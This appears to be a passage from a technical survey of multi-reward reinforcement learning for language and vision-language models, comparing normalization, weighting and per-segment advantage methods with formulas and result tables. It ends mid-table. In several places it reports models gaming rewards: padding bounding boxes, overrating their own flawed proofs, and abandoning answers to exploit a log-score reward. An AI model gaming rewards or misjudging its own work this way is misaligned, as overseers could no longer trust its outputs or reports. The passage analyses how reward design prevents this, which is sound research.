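In programming, the rewards were the share of tests passed and a length reward for programs that passed every test. GDPO's pass rate was 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's on all four benchmarks. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods' pass rates were nearly equal, but GDPO's rate of overlong responses was 2.7 to 4.1 points lower and its rate of programs with errors was 0.7 to 2.0 points lower.

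Other groups have found smaller gains or none. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trained four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with seven rewards. GDPO's average over four programming benchmarks was within 0.2 points of GRPO's for the three smaller models and 1.6 points higher for the largest. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) reports that normalizing rewards separately failed for a search agent with five rewards.

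Hu and colleagues keep the weighted sum and change only the divisor, to $\sqrt{\sum_{k,l}\rho_{kl}}$, where $\rho_{kl}$ is the correlation between two rewards within the group. This preserves the developer's exchange rate between rewards, because every rollout in a group has the same divisor. With a single reward, the divisor is 1, which is equivalent to not dividing by the standard deviation. This method beat GRPO's average at all four sizes, by 0.8 to 4.2 points, so a summed reward evidently doesn't need GRPO's division if the individual rewards have reasonable scales.

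Separate normalization also works with continuous scores. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a captioner on precision, recall and language quality. The paper compares the result with CapRL, the captioner rewarded only for how well a text-only model could answer questions from its captions. Relative to the same 3-billion-parameter base model, CapRL gained 12.6 points on a question-answering test but lost 16.6 on a test of which captions a judge prefers, and its captions were three times as long. BalCapRL gained 5.0 points on the question-answering test and 30.2 on the preference test.

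### Conditioned rewards

A developer who cares more about correctness than length can make the length reward depend on correctness:

$$\tilde r_{\text{length}}=\begin{cases}1&\text{if the response is within the limit and the answer is right,}\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A secondary reward can be counted only when a more important one passes a threshold. For example, if a short response gets a bonus $w$ only when its answer is correct, a short wrong answer gets no reward. With a reward of 1 for correctness, the expected total for a short response is $(1+w)\,p_s$, where $p_s$ is its success rate. With $w=1$, a longer response therefore has the higher expected total whenever it more than doubles the success rate. On a question where extra length raises that rate from 10% to 30%, the conditioned sum favors the long response, while the plain sum favors the short one.

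In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, conditioning loosened the length limit. When the 7-billion-parameter model was trained with GRPO, overlong responses on AIME rose from 2.1% to 29.2%, and accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%. With GDPO, overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, and accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, higher than the model's accuracy before training. Conditioning also made the weights more useful, as lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of long responses.

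Conditioning has a drawback on hard questions. If every answer in a group is wrong, they all get a secondary reward of zero, so the model learns nothing about length from that group.

Developers use conditions for other purposes too. Hu and colleagues reward a fast program only if it passes all the tests, since a program that does nothing would also be fast. Ye and colleagues count language quality only if a caption's length is within a set range relative to a reference caption, because short captions can inflate precision and long ones can inflate recall.

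### Weights that change during training

A reward that the model has nearly mastered still varies a little, and GDPO scales up that variation. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, give an example in which fluctuations of ±0.05 in one reward become ±1.41 after normalization, about as large as the real differences in another. Their method, Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting, computes each reward's coefficient of variation over the batch and weights the rewards in proportion to it:

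$$\mathrm{CV}_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k},\qquad w_k=\frac{\mathrm{CV}_k}{\sum_l\mathrm{CV}_l}.$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is the reward's standard deviation and $\mu_k$ its mean, after a shift if the reward can be negative. A reward of 0 or 1 has a coefficient of 1 when the model earns it half the time and 0.23 when it earns it 95% of the time. GDPO divides each reward by its standard deviation, and SAW multiplies it by the standard deviation over the mean. If rewards vary about as much within groups as across the batch, combining the two divides each reward by its mean. A reward that the model almost always earns has a mean close to 1, so it is no longer amplified.

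The next table gives accuracy on tool calling, in percent, with and without SAW.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with SAW | GDPO | GDPO with SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.6 | 33.5 | 33.8 | 34.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.3 | 36.4 | 35.6 | 36.6 |

The gains are small, and with the larger model, GDPO alone did worse than GRPO. But SAW added less than 3% to training time, whereas a method that derives the weights from each reward's gradient added 159–189% and reached similar accuracy. As He and colleagues acknowledge, adding a constant to a reward changes its coefficient of variation, so the weights depend partly on which value a developer chooses as zero. They tested only two rewards at a time.

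### Separate policies

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) objects that all these methods still combine the rewards before the update. A helpful but unsafe response gets a single number for both qualities, and normalizing the rewards first only changes how much one counts against the other.

Their method, PRISM, trains one positive policy for each reward and one negative policy for responses that do badly on any of them. All the policies share one network and differ only in a short learned prefix. To generate a token, PRISM runs the network once per prefix and combines the logits, the scores that the network converts into token probabilities:

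$$\ell=\sum_k\alpha_k\,\ell_k^{+}-\gamma\,\ell^{-}.$$

The coefficients $\alpha_k$ set the priority of each reward, and users can change them after training. When Liang and colleagues raised the coefficient for one of three rewards, the corresponding measure improved each time.

The PRISM experiments trained models on science questions with rewards for correctness and format. With DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, PRISM scored 62.7 overall, compared with 45.0 for GDPO, though much of that lead comes from format. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, 81% of PRISM's responses had the right format, compared with at most 28% for the other methods, while its accuracy was 33.0%, compared with at most 30.8%. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the paper reports a lead of 8.0 points over GDPO, but one of the averages used to calculate that lead doesn't match its components. Recalculating the average reduces the lead to about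 2.6 points. With Qwen2.5-3B, PRISM led the best alternative by 0.6 points.

PRISM doesn't fully remove the conflict between rewards either, because every positive policy updates the same network. In a tool-calling test, replacing the separate positive policies with a single one lowered accuracy only from 53.5% to 52.6%. PRISM also multiplies the computation for each generated token by the number of rewards plus one.

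### A proof and the model's assessment of it

Sometimes one part of an output is a judgment about another part, and the sum of the rewards then determines whether an honest judgment pays. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, noticed that their model tended to call its own proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They had it write a proof followed by an analysis that ends in a score, and trained it on

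$$R=R_{\text{format}}\cdot\big[0.76\,s+0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m\big].$$

Here $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof (0, 0.5 or 1), $s'$ is the model's own score, and $m$ rates whether the flaws listed in the analysis exist and justify the score. Without $m$, a model could invent flaws in a bad proof and still earn full marks for scoring it low.

If the format is right and $m=1$, a correct proof that the model rates as correct earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the model rates it as worthless and 0 if the model rates it as correct. Once the proof is written, the model therefore earns more by rating it accurately, but the weights must also favor attempting a good proof over deliberately writing a bad one. Suppose an attempt has a probability $p$ of being correct and is otherwise worthless. Even if the model always rates it as worthless, it earns $0.24+0.52p$ on average, more than the 0.24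 for a deliberately bad proof. If the two weights were swapped, a bad proof rated as worthless would earn 0.76 and beat any attempt with a success rate below 76%.

The formula rewards the right verdict but not an accurate statement of uncertainty. Its expected value is linear in $s'$, so the model does best by reporting 1 if the proof is more likely correct than worthless, whether the chance is 51% or 99%, and 0 if it is less likely. The formula also measures honesty by agreement with the verifier, which is itself a trained model.

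Shao and colleagues trained with GRPO, which normally gives every token the total reward. Suppose the model writes correct proofs in two rollouts and recognizes them as correct. In a third it admits that its proof is worthless, and in a fourth it claims that a worthless proof is correct. The totals are 1, 1, 0.24 and 0, with a mean of 0.56. The centered reward is −0.32 for the admission and −0.56 for the false claim, so this update discourages both, the false claim more strongly. With the assessment reward alone, the admission would get +0.06 and the false claim −0.18. On average, however, the proof's reward cancels out of the analysis tokens' update before the division by the standard deviation, as it did for descriptions and answers.

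The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad when it could generate, check and revise many proofs. When it used its own scores to pick the best of 32 proofs, the verifier rated its choices well above the average proof. The paper doesn't compare training with and without the assessment reward, so it is unclear how much that reward contributed.

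### An answer and a stated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use a reward that does elicit probabilities. Their method, RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), has the model state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 after its answer. With $c=1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=c-(q-c)^2.$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

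$$p-\big[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\big],$$

which is highest at $q=p$, where it equals $p^2$. Stating the true probability is therefore the best report for any answer, and since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the best answer is the one most likely to be right.

Not every honest scoring rule has this second property. The logarithmic score also makes $q=p$ the best report, but the expected total is then $p+p\log p+(1-p)\log(1-p)$. This is negative for $p$ between 0 and about 0.65, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. A model with a 50% chance of being right would therefore do better to give the deliberately wrong answer. Damani and colleagues prove that the sum encourages both accuracy and honesty if, at every honestly stated confidence, the penalty for a right answer exceeds the penalty for a wrong one by no more than the reward for being right. The Brier score with a weight of 1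 just meets this condition. With a weight of 2, a deliberately wrong answer would earn more on average than any answer with less than a 50% chance of being right.

Qwen2.5-7B was trained on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, with some of the necessary paragraphs removed. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets (%) | Calibration error |
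|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

Prompting the model trained only for correctness to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its error on HotpotQA only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. In a separate run on mathematics, calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 while accuracy stayed almost the same.

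These guarantees hold for the plain sum of the two rewards, and Damani and colleagues removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Normalizing the two rewards separately, as GDPO does, could undo the guarantees. Suppose that on a hard question every rollout states 30% confidence and 30% of the answers are right. A right answer gets a total reward of $1-0.49=0.51$ and a wrong one gets −0.09, so the sum favors right answers. But the Brier term alone is −0.49 for right answers and −0.09 for wrong ones, so after separate normalization it is the exact opposite of the normalized correctness reward. The two cancel when added, and the model learns nothing from its right answers.

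## Different training signals for different parts of an output

A response that earns several rewards doesn't need a single advantage. If a program can tell which tokens belong to the description, the reasoning and the answer, it can multiply the gradient of each part by a different number. For a token in segment $s$, the advantage is

$$A_s=\sum_k w_{sk}\,\tilde r_k,$$

where $\tilde r_k$ is reward $k$ after normalization within the group. GDPO uses the same weights for every segment. In the exact gradient, a reward has one weight in all the segments that can influence it and a weight of zero in the rest. Developers can choose other weights too, but they always need a reliable way to find where each segment begins and ends.

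### SCOUT's scene, analysis and answer

*SCOUT* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trains vision-language models to answer spatial questions, such as which of two objects is closer to a third. Tags divide the output into a caption, a list of objects with their bounding boxes and depths, an analysis and an answer. The models first learn this format from about 6,000 worked examples, then train with reinforcement learning on about 18,600 questions, with eight rollouts per question.

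Each rollout has five rewards. For grounding and depth, a program first pairs the listed objects with reference objects.

| Reward | Value |
|---|---|
| Grounding | Average overlap of the paired boxes, minus 0.2 for each box beyond the reference number |
| Depth | Average of $\exp(-2\lvert d-d^*\rvert/d^*)$ over the pairs, where $d$ is the stated depth and $d^*$ the reference |
| Consistency | 1 if the base model finds the right answer from the question and the written reasoning, without the image |
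| Accuracy | 1 if the answer is right |
| Format | 1 if the tags are in order |

The consistency reward has a misleading name, because the reward compares the reader's answer with the known answer, not the model's own. It applies the reader test from caption training to reasoning.

After normalizing each reward within the group, SCOUT adds the accuracy and format rewards to get an outcome advantage $O$. The three segments then get

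$$\begin{aligned}A_{\text{scene}}&=0.3\,(\tilde r_{\text{grounding}}+\tilde r_{\text{depth}})+0.7\,O,\\ A_{\text{analysis}}&=0.3\,\tilde r_{\text{consistency}}+0.7\,O,\\ A_{\text{answer}}&=O.\end{aligned}$$

The caption receives the same advantage as the scene. Zhou and colleagues combine the outcome reward with local rewards because a model trained only on local rewards might learn to produce accurate boxes without learning to answer correctly.

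Suppose a model is asked whether a mug or a lamp is closer to the camera. In one rollout, it lists both objects accurately, but in its analysis it treats the object with the greater depth as the closer one, and it wrongly answers "the lamp".

| Reward | This rollout | Group mean | Standard deviation | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.20 | +1 |
| Depth | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.20 | +1 |
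| Consistency | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1 |
| Accuracy | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1 |
| Format | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The outcome advantage is −1. The scene gets $0.3\times 2-0.7=-0.1$, the analysis gets $-0.3-0.7=-1$, and the answer gets −1. With the outcome advantage alone, the accurate scene would also have received −1, so SCOUT removes most of its penalty but doesn't reinforce it.

### SCOUT and the exact gradient

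Suppose we want to maximize the expected weighted sum of all five rewards, with weights of 0.3 for grounding, depth and consistency and 0.7 for accuracy and format. Ignoring normalization, the exact gradient of this objective differs from SCOUT's in two places.

| Segment | SCOUT | Exact gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 0.3 grounding, 0.3 depth, 0.7 outcome | The same, plus 0.3 consistency |
| Analysis | 0.3 consistency, 0.7 outcome | The same |
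| Answer | 1.0 outcome | 0.7 outcome |

The larger weight on the answer only speeds up learning on the answer tokens relative to the rest. Leaving the consistency reward out of the scene's advantage matters more, because the analysis uses the scene's objects and depths. In the rollout above, including that reward would lower the scene's advantage from −0.1 to −0.4, even though the scene is accurate. Omitting it therefore removes some noise from the scene's update but also biases the update.

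This bias matters because the grounding reward averages over paired objects only, so it does not penalize leaving out a difficult object. Suppose the lamp is half hidden. Listing both objects scores 0.7 for grounding and 0.8 for depth, while listing only the mug scores 0.9 for each. If the model can still see the lamp while it reasons, it may answer equally well in both cases. The reward on SCOUT's scene tokens is then 0.3 higher for the shorter list, before weighting and normalization. Suppose also that a reader without the image succeeds 90% of the time with both objects listed and 50% with only the mug. The consistency reward is then 0.4 higher for the full list, and the exact gradient would favor that list instead.

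### SCOUT's results

On three general benchmarks of spatial understanding, training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 60.7% to 77.6% and that of the 7-billion-parameter version from 70.2% to 79.7%. On three harder benchmarks, the smaller model's score rose from 52.0% to 58.3% and the larger model's from 57.9% to 61.8%. Scores for estimating quantities in videos fell, from 40.5% to 29.4% for the larger model.

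Most of the improvement doesn't depend on separate advantages. The next table gives the smaller model's average over all six benchmarks.

| Training | Average (%) |
|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 55.18 |
| GRPO with ordinary reasoning | 63.90 |
| GRPO with tagged segments and outcome rewards | 65.15 |
| The same with process rewards, but one advantage for all tokens | 65.24 |
| SCOUT without the scene's local rewards | 65.73 |
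| SCOUT without the analysis's local reward | 65.20 |
| SCOUT | 67.94 |

Adding process rewards to a single advantage raised the score by only 0.1 points, and giving the segments separate advantages raised it by another 2.7. This evidence for finer credit assignment is unusually direct but not strong. Judging by the increments in the scores, BLINK's depth test has 124 questions and SpatialBench has 174, so six more right answers on BLINK and nine more on SpatialBench account for 1.7 of the 2.7 points. Zhou and colleagues also report the best of the checkpoints they saved every 50 steps, which can exaggerate small differences.

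The training curves give clearer evidence. Grounding and depth did not improve without the scene's local rewards, and consistency collapsed without the analysis's local reward. The model evidently did not learn these skills from the outcome reward alone.

### When a segment should not get a later reward

*Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues, 2026) trains each segment of an output only on that segment's own reward. The model solves a mathematics problem and then states its confidence. The reward for the solution depends on correctness, and the reward for the confidence statement comes from the Brier score or another scoring rule.

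The solution also influences the confidence reward, so using separate advantages departs from the gradient of the summed reward. This is useful here, because following that gradient exactly is no advantage if the sum is a poor objective. When Pavlenko and colleagues trained on the sum of correctness and a logarithmic score, the model often stopped answering and stated extremely low confidence, which can earn a higher total reward than an honest attempt. With separate advantages, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same score reached 76.7% on MATH-500.

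The confidence statement still needs a baseline that takes the solution into account. Pavlenko and colleagues use the average reward among rollouts with the same correctness, which requires no extra sampling. For a 3-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, this baseline gave a calibration error of 0.030 and an accuracy of 67.9%, compared with 0.069 and 66.4% for the ordinary group mean and 0.059 and 68.7% for RLCR's summed reward. With a larger model, the group mean gave the lowest calibration error but also the lowest accuracy.

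This baseline fails when one kind of result is rare in a group. If a group has only one wrong answer, the average reward for wrong answers is that answer's own reward, so its advantage is zero and the model isn't penalized for being confident in it. This happens less often in larger groups, and Pavlenko and colleagues used groups of 32.

### Finding visual steps without tags

Free-form reasoning has no tags to separate reading an image from thinking about it. *PDCR* treats each sentence or line as a step $h_k$ and computes its probability twice, with the real image $I$ and with a blank white one:

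$$V_k=\log\pi_\theta(h_k\mid I,q,h_{<k})-\log\pi_\theta(h_k\mid I_{\text{white}},q,h_{<k}).$$

In the bar-chart question, hiding the image makes "the third bar is at 35" much less probable but hardly changes the probability of "60 − 35 = 25", because the earlier text already contains both numbers. In *Structured Role-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that hiding the image lowered the log-probability of description tokens by 0.20 to 0.29 on average, and that of reasoning tokens by only 0.01 to 0.05.

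Otsu's method then splits the steps into two groups at the threshold that minimizes variation within the groups. Given scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 2.1 and 2.5, it puts the last two steps in the visual group.

PDCR gives each step a process reward equal to the increase it causes in the log-probability of the known answer. A step's return $G$ is the discounted sum of its own reward and all later ones. PACR, which PDCR extends, rescales all the returns in a group together, using $(G-\min)/(\max-\min)$. PDCR rescales the returns of visual and textual steps separately.

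The method rescales visual and textual returns separately because textual steps are more common. GPT-5 labelled the steps in 10,000 pieces of reasoning and classed 31.4% as visual and 68.6% as textual. When all the returns are rescaled together, the minimum and maximum therefore tend to come from textual steps. For example, if textual returns run from −1 to 3 and the two visual steps have returns of 0.2 and 0.6, joint rescaling gives the visual steps 0.3 and 0.4, while separate rescaling gives them 0 and 1. Each step's final advantage is 0.7 times the outcome advantage plus 0.3 times the process advantage obtained from this rescaling.

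The next table shows average scores over seven benchmarks, in percent. For the random split, the researchers randomly assigned steps to the two groups.

| Model | GRPO | PACR | Random split | PDCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 43.6 | 44.4 | 44.1 | 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.5 | 52.2 | 52.3 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.3 | 58.5 | – | 59.1 |

PDCR gains 0.6 to 0.8 points over PACR, and a random split removes most or all of that gain. Differences this small could change with another training run. The detector also makes many errors. It matches the labels on 76.2% of steps, while calling every step textual would match them on 68.6%. Some steps are hard to place in either group, such as judging the distance between two objects while working out their relative positions.

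Separate rescaling has another drawback. Suppose that at some point, looking at the chart again would help more than further arithmetic. The process reward can't reliably train this preference if it compares visual steps only with other visual steps. The baseline then effectively depends on which kind of step the model chose, which biases the training of that choice. The outcome advantage still carries some information about which kind of step is better.

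### Advantages by type of action

*MAVEN* (Gao and Marttinen, 2026) divides a response by what each part does. The model answers questions about a long text while keeping a list of evidence. It can add a passage to the list, drop one, link two, or give its answer. It chooses the order of these actions and marks each one with a tag.

The method, which uses what Gao and Marttinen call evidence-state rewards, measures how well the list supports the known answer. A second, frozen model sees only the question and the evidence $E$. If $\ell(E)$ is its average negative log-probability per token of the known answer, the value of the evidence is approximately

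$$V(E)=\frac{\ell(\varnothing)-\ell(E)}{\ell(\varnothing)}.$$

The reward for dropping a passage is the resulting change in $V$. The reward for adding one is 0.6 times the immediate change in $V$, plus 0.4 times the amount by which the final value would fall without that passage. The second term credits evidence that becomes useful only after the model finds something else. The reward for linking two passages is the extra value they have together, and the reward for a correct answer is 1.

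Each action's tokens train only on that action's reward, normalized against actions of the same type in the group. A bad addition can therefore get a negative advantage while the later drop that corrects it gets a positive one. This also discourages the model from adding bad evidence in order to be rewarded for removing it. If a misleading passage lowers $V$ by 0.2, adding it earns −0.12 and dropping it earns +0.2. If the addition also trained on the later reward, with equal weights, its combined reward would be positive. Gao and Marttinen also give drops a smaller weight and allow at most three per response, which further guards against this.

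On LongBench v2, a benchmark of long-document questions, MAVEN scored 36.6% with Llama-3.1-8B, 43.5% with Qwen2.5-14B and 48.8% with Qwen3-30B-A3B. Rewarding only the answer gave 32.0%, 38.8% and 43.5%. The best alternatives, which also rewarded the model for ending with the right passages, scored 3.2 to 4.0 points lower than MAVEN. The methods differ in their rewards as well as in how they assign those rewards to tokens, so these comparisons don't isolate the benefit of separate advantages.

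Normalizing by type can also encourage a harmful action. If a group contains two drops with rewards of −0.1 and −0.3, the less harmful one gets a positive advantage even though both removed useful evidence. As in PDCR, the process rewards are better for learning how to perform an action than when to choose it.

### A separate reward for deciding whether to think

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ADaPT*, give a separate reward to a single token. The first token of the response selects either long reasoning or a short answer. For each question, $p_{\text{long}}$ and $p_{\text{short}}$ are the success rates of the two modes among the rollouts. Choosing long reasoning earns

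$$r_{\text{think}}=\alpha(\gamma-p_{\text{short}})+(1-\alpha)(p_{\text{long}}-p_{\text{short}}),$$

where $\gamma$ is the accuracy that short answers should reach and $\alpha$ balances the two terms. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.8$, the reward is −0.025 if short answers succeed 90% of the time and long ones 95%. It is +0.5 if the rates are 30% and 80%.

The first token trains on the efficiency reward plus the reward for a correct answer, and later tokens train only on correctness. Before normalization, these are the weights in the exact two-part gradient, where $z$ is the first token and $a$ is the rest. Li and colleagues argue that giving an efficiency reward to every token biases training against long reasoning. This is true of a length penalty, because later tokens help determine the length. But if the first token alone determines the reward, applying it to later tokens adds noise but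 no bias, unless the method divides by the standard deviation.

Li and colleagues start half of the rollouts with each mode so that the model gets enough practice with both. Ordinary clipping then compares the model's current probability with this forced 50%. At the usual limit of 0.2, it stops the first token's gradient from pushing the probability of long reasoning above 60% or below 40%. They therefore cap the ratio for this token without setting its gradient to zero.

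With Qwen2.5-7B, ADaPT's average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 62.7%, compared with 63.3% for GRPO after the same supervised training. Average response length fell from 1,540 tokens to 1,031. On commonsense questions, responses shrank from 391 tokens to 65 and accuracy rose from 84.3% to 86.7%, but on olympiad problems accuracy fell from 39.5% to 35.8%. When the researchers forced long reasoning on every question, average accuracy was 63.7%, so training the model to choose had not damaged its ability to reason at length. The experiments include no run that gave the same mode reward to every token, which would have directly tested the effect of separating the training signals.

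### Wrong boundaries, gamed rewards and the outcome's share

Tags identify the section that text appears in, but the text may not serve that section's purpose. If SCOUT's model writes a deduction in the scene section, SCOUT trains that deduction on the rewards for boxes and depths. Pavlenko and colleagues warn that incorrect segmentation can bring back the interference between objectives that separate advantages are meant to prevent. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a strict format may not suit other visual tasks well.

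*Credit the Right Box* (2026) uses even smaller segments, adding a local advantage to the tokens that describe each predicted object. It also gives every well-formed response a base reward of 4 to discourage outputs that a program can't parse. As a side effect, a malformed response can greatly increase the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and dividing by it shrinks the differences between the advantages of well-formed responses. Suppose that in a group of eight, four responses earn 4, three earn 5 and one malformed response earns 0. The advantages of the responses that earn 4 and 5 differ by about 0.65. If all eight are well formed, with half earning 4 and half earning 5, the difference is 2.

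A model can also game local rewards without moving any boundaries. Earlier models rewarded for locating objects learned to produce many boxes, so SCOUT deducts 0.2 for each surplus box. An extra box then increases the reward only if it raises the average overlap by more than 0.2. The deduction doesn't discourage the model from leaving objects out.

If the outcome's share is too small, the model can improve its intermediate text without improving its answers. In the mug-and-lamp rollout, raising the local share from 0.3 to 0.5 raises the scene's advantage from −0.1 to +0.5, and a share of 0.7 raises it to +1.1. SCOUT's average score was 67.9% with a local share of 0.3, 66.8% with 0.5 and 66.2% with 0.7. GRPO with outcome rewards alone, which is nearly the same as a local share of zero, scored 65.2%, so even a large local share was better than none in these runs. In MAVEN, performance on a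 subset of 120 questions was best when the answer's weight equaled the combined weight of the other actions.

Jiang and colleagues use no local rewards. Instead, they multiply the outcome advantage by a different amount for each token. After a success, description tokens that depend strongly on the image get more weight, as do reasoning tokens that depend strongly on the description. After a failure, these tokens get a smaller penalty. Because the multipliers are always positive, an accurate description in a failed rollout still becomes less likely, whereas in SCOUT it can get a positive advantage. The method also measures dependence rather than accuracy, and a misreading of a chart may depend on the image as much as a correct reading does.

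On nine benchmarks, this method averaged 55.0% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 50.8% for GRPO and 49.4% for the released Vision-SR1 model, which was trained on different data. The method also penalizes uncertainty in the generated tokens. It scored 50.7% without that penalty, and 51.6% with the penalty but without the adjustment for description tokens. The gain therefore depends on both parts, but no run added the penalty to plain GRPO, so the penalty's effect alone is unknown.

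## Measuring a reasoning step by resampling what follows

SCOUT could reward a list of objects because it had reference boxes to compare the list with. A step of free-form reasoning usually has no such reference, but the outcome reward alone can define its value. A step is useful if the model succeeds more often when it continues from just after the step than from just before it.

### Credit as a change in the chance of success

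Let $s_k$ be the prompt plus the first $k$ steps of an output, and let $p(s_k)$ be the probability that the current model reaches a right answer when it continues from there. The credit of step $k$ is

$$\Delta_k=p(s_k)-p(s_{k-1}).$$

After the last step $m$ the answer is fixed, so $p(s_m)$ equals the reward $R$, which is 1 or 0. When the credits are added up, every intermediate probability appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

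$$\sum_{k=1}^{m}\Delta_k=R-p(s_0).$$

The credits therefore add up to the difference between the outcome and the starting probability. In rollout 1 of the bar-chart example, the description was accurate but the reasoning subtracted the wrong quarter. The probabilities might be as follows.

| Point in the output | Chance of success | Credit of the part just written |
|---|---|---|
| Before any text | 0.5 | – |
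| After the accurate description | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| After choosing the wrong quarter | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| After the answer "5" | 0 | −0.1 |

The credits add up to −0.5, which is the advantage that REINFORCE with a baseline of 0.5 would give to every token.

Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, prove that this credit is exactly the advantage in the policy gradient. Appending a given token to a text has only one possible result, so the expected reward after choosing the token is the success probability of the longer text. Subtracting the probability from before the token gives $\Delta_k$, and

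$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k}\Delta_k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid s_{k-1})\Big],$$

where $y_k$ is the token or step that turns $s_{k-1}$ into $s_k$.

They also show that if the group is large, GRPO's update has the same direction on average as one that uses $\Delta_k$. The final reward, averaged over everything that could follow a token, is $p(s_k)$. The baseline $p(s_{k-1})$ does not depend on the choice of token, so subtracting it gives $\Delta_k$ without changing the average update. GRPO's division by the standard deviation only changes how much each question counts. Measuring the credit of each step therefore removes noise caused by the rest of the output without changing the goal of training.

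Pang and Wang interpret the credit as information, so a step that raises the probability from $p$ to $p'$ supplies $\log_2(p'/p)$ bits toward a solution. Rises from 1% to 2% and from 50% to 100% each supply one bit, but their credits are 0.01 and 0.5. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to find inputs that produce a given output from a string function and compared the strategies that different training tasks encourage, but did not measure the credit of individual steps.

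### Counting successes

To estimate $p(s_k)$, a training program cuts off the output after step $k$, feeds the prompt and the partial output back into the model, and samples $n$ continuations. The estimate $\hat p$ is the fraction of continuations that end in a correct answer, and its standard error is about $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$.

Suppose 2 of 8 continuations succeed from just before a step and 6 of 8 from just after it. The estimated credit is $0.75-0.25=0.5$. Each of the two rates has a standard error of 0.15, so their difference has one of

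$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25\times0.75}{8}+\frac{0.75\times0.25}{8}}\approx0.22.$$

A rough 95% interval for the credit runs from 0.08 to 0.92. The step probably helped, but the interval is too wide to tell by how much. Most steps matter far less. At success rates near 50%, measuring a credit of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.025 takes 800 continuations on each side.

Noise is a bigger problem when the goal is to find the worst step. If an output has 20 steps and none of them changes the success rate from 50%, sampling eight continuations at each point gives a roughly even chance that some step appears to lower the success rate by 50 percentage points or more. Neighboring steps' credits also share an estimate, so a value that is too high after one step raises that step's credit and lowers the next step's by the same amount.

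The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. For an output of 20 equal steps, sampling eight continuations from the start and from each of the 19 points between steps takes about as many tokens as 84 complete outputs. If steps keep the same length, the number of tokens grows with the square of the output's length, because a longer output has more points to measure and more text to generate after each one.

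Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, in *VinePPO*, nevertheless made this practical for short solutions in 2024. They kept PPO but replaced its learned value network, which often failed to tell promising steps from unproductive ones, with the average reward of sampled continuations $c_1,\dots,c_n$:

$$\hat p(s)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}R(s,c_j),\qquad \hat A_k=\hat p(s_k)-\hat p(s_{k-1}).$$

This formula applies when the reward arrives only at the end and is not discounted. The method computes one advantage for each reasoning step and gives it to all the tokens in that step. The estimate is unbiased for any number of continuations, and using more of them reduces the noise.

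On MATH and GSM8K, VinePPO beat PPO and the other baselines in up to 3.0 times less wall-clock time, so its better updates saved more time than the extra sampling took. It also had higher test accuracy at the same training accuracy. Solutions in both datasets are short compared with those of current reasoning models, and the compute needed for sampling grows quadratically with response length, so the time saving may not carry over to responses of tens of thousands of tokens.

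### Several answers for each thought

Measuring a single point, such as the boundary between the reasoning and the answer, takes much less compute. *Latent Thought Credit* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for models whose reasoning is not text. At each position of a "latent thought", the model feeds itself a weighted mixture of the vectors that represent words, instead of choosing one word. Random noise in the mixture weights makes one thought differ from another.

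For each question, the method samples $K$ thoughts and then $M$ answers after each thought. The mean reward $\hat\mu_i$ of a thought's answers estimates its chance of success, and the two parts get separate advantages:

$$A_i^{\text{think}}=\frac{\hat\mu_i-\operatorname{mean}(\hat\mu)}{\operatorname{std}(\hat\mu)},\qquad A_{ij}^{\text{ans}}=\frac{r_{ij}-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}.$$

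The first mean covers the $K$ thoughts, and the second covers all $KM$ answers. Another loss trains the model to reproduce the thoughts that have high advantages.

The main experiments use two thoughts with four answers each. With only two thoughts, dividing by the standard deviation turns any difference in their scores into advantages of +1 and −1, so the extra answers only help determine which thought is better.

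Zhao and colleagues measured how hard that decision is. For 256 GSM8K questions, they sampled four thoughts per question and 40 answers per thought. They used up to eight of each thought's answers for the estimate and the other 32 as a reference. In the table, a ranking error of 0.5 equals random guessing, and a tie between two estimates counts as half an error.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | After |
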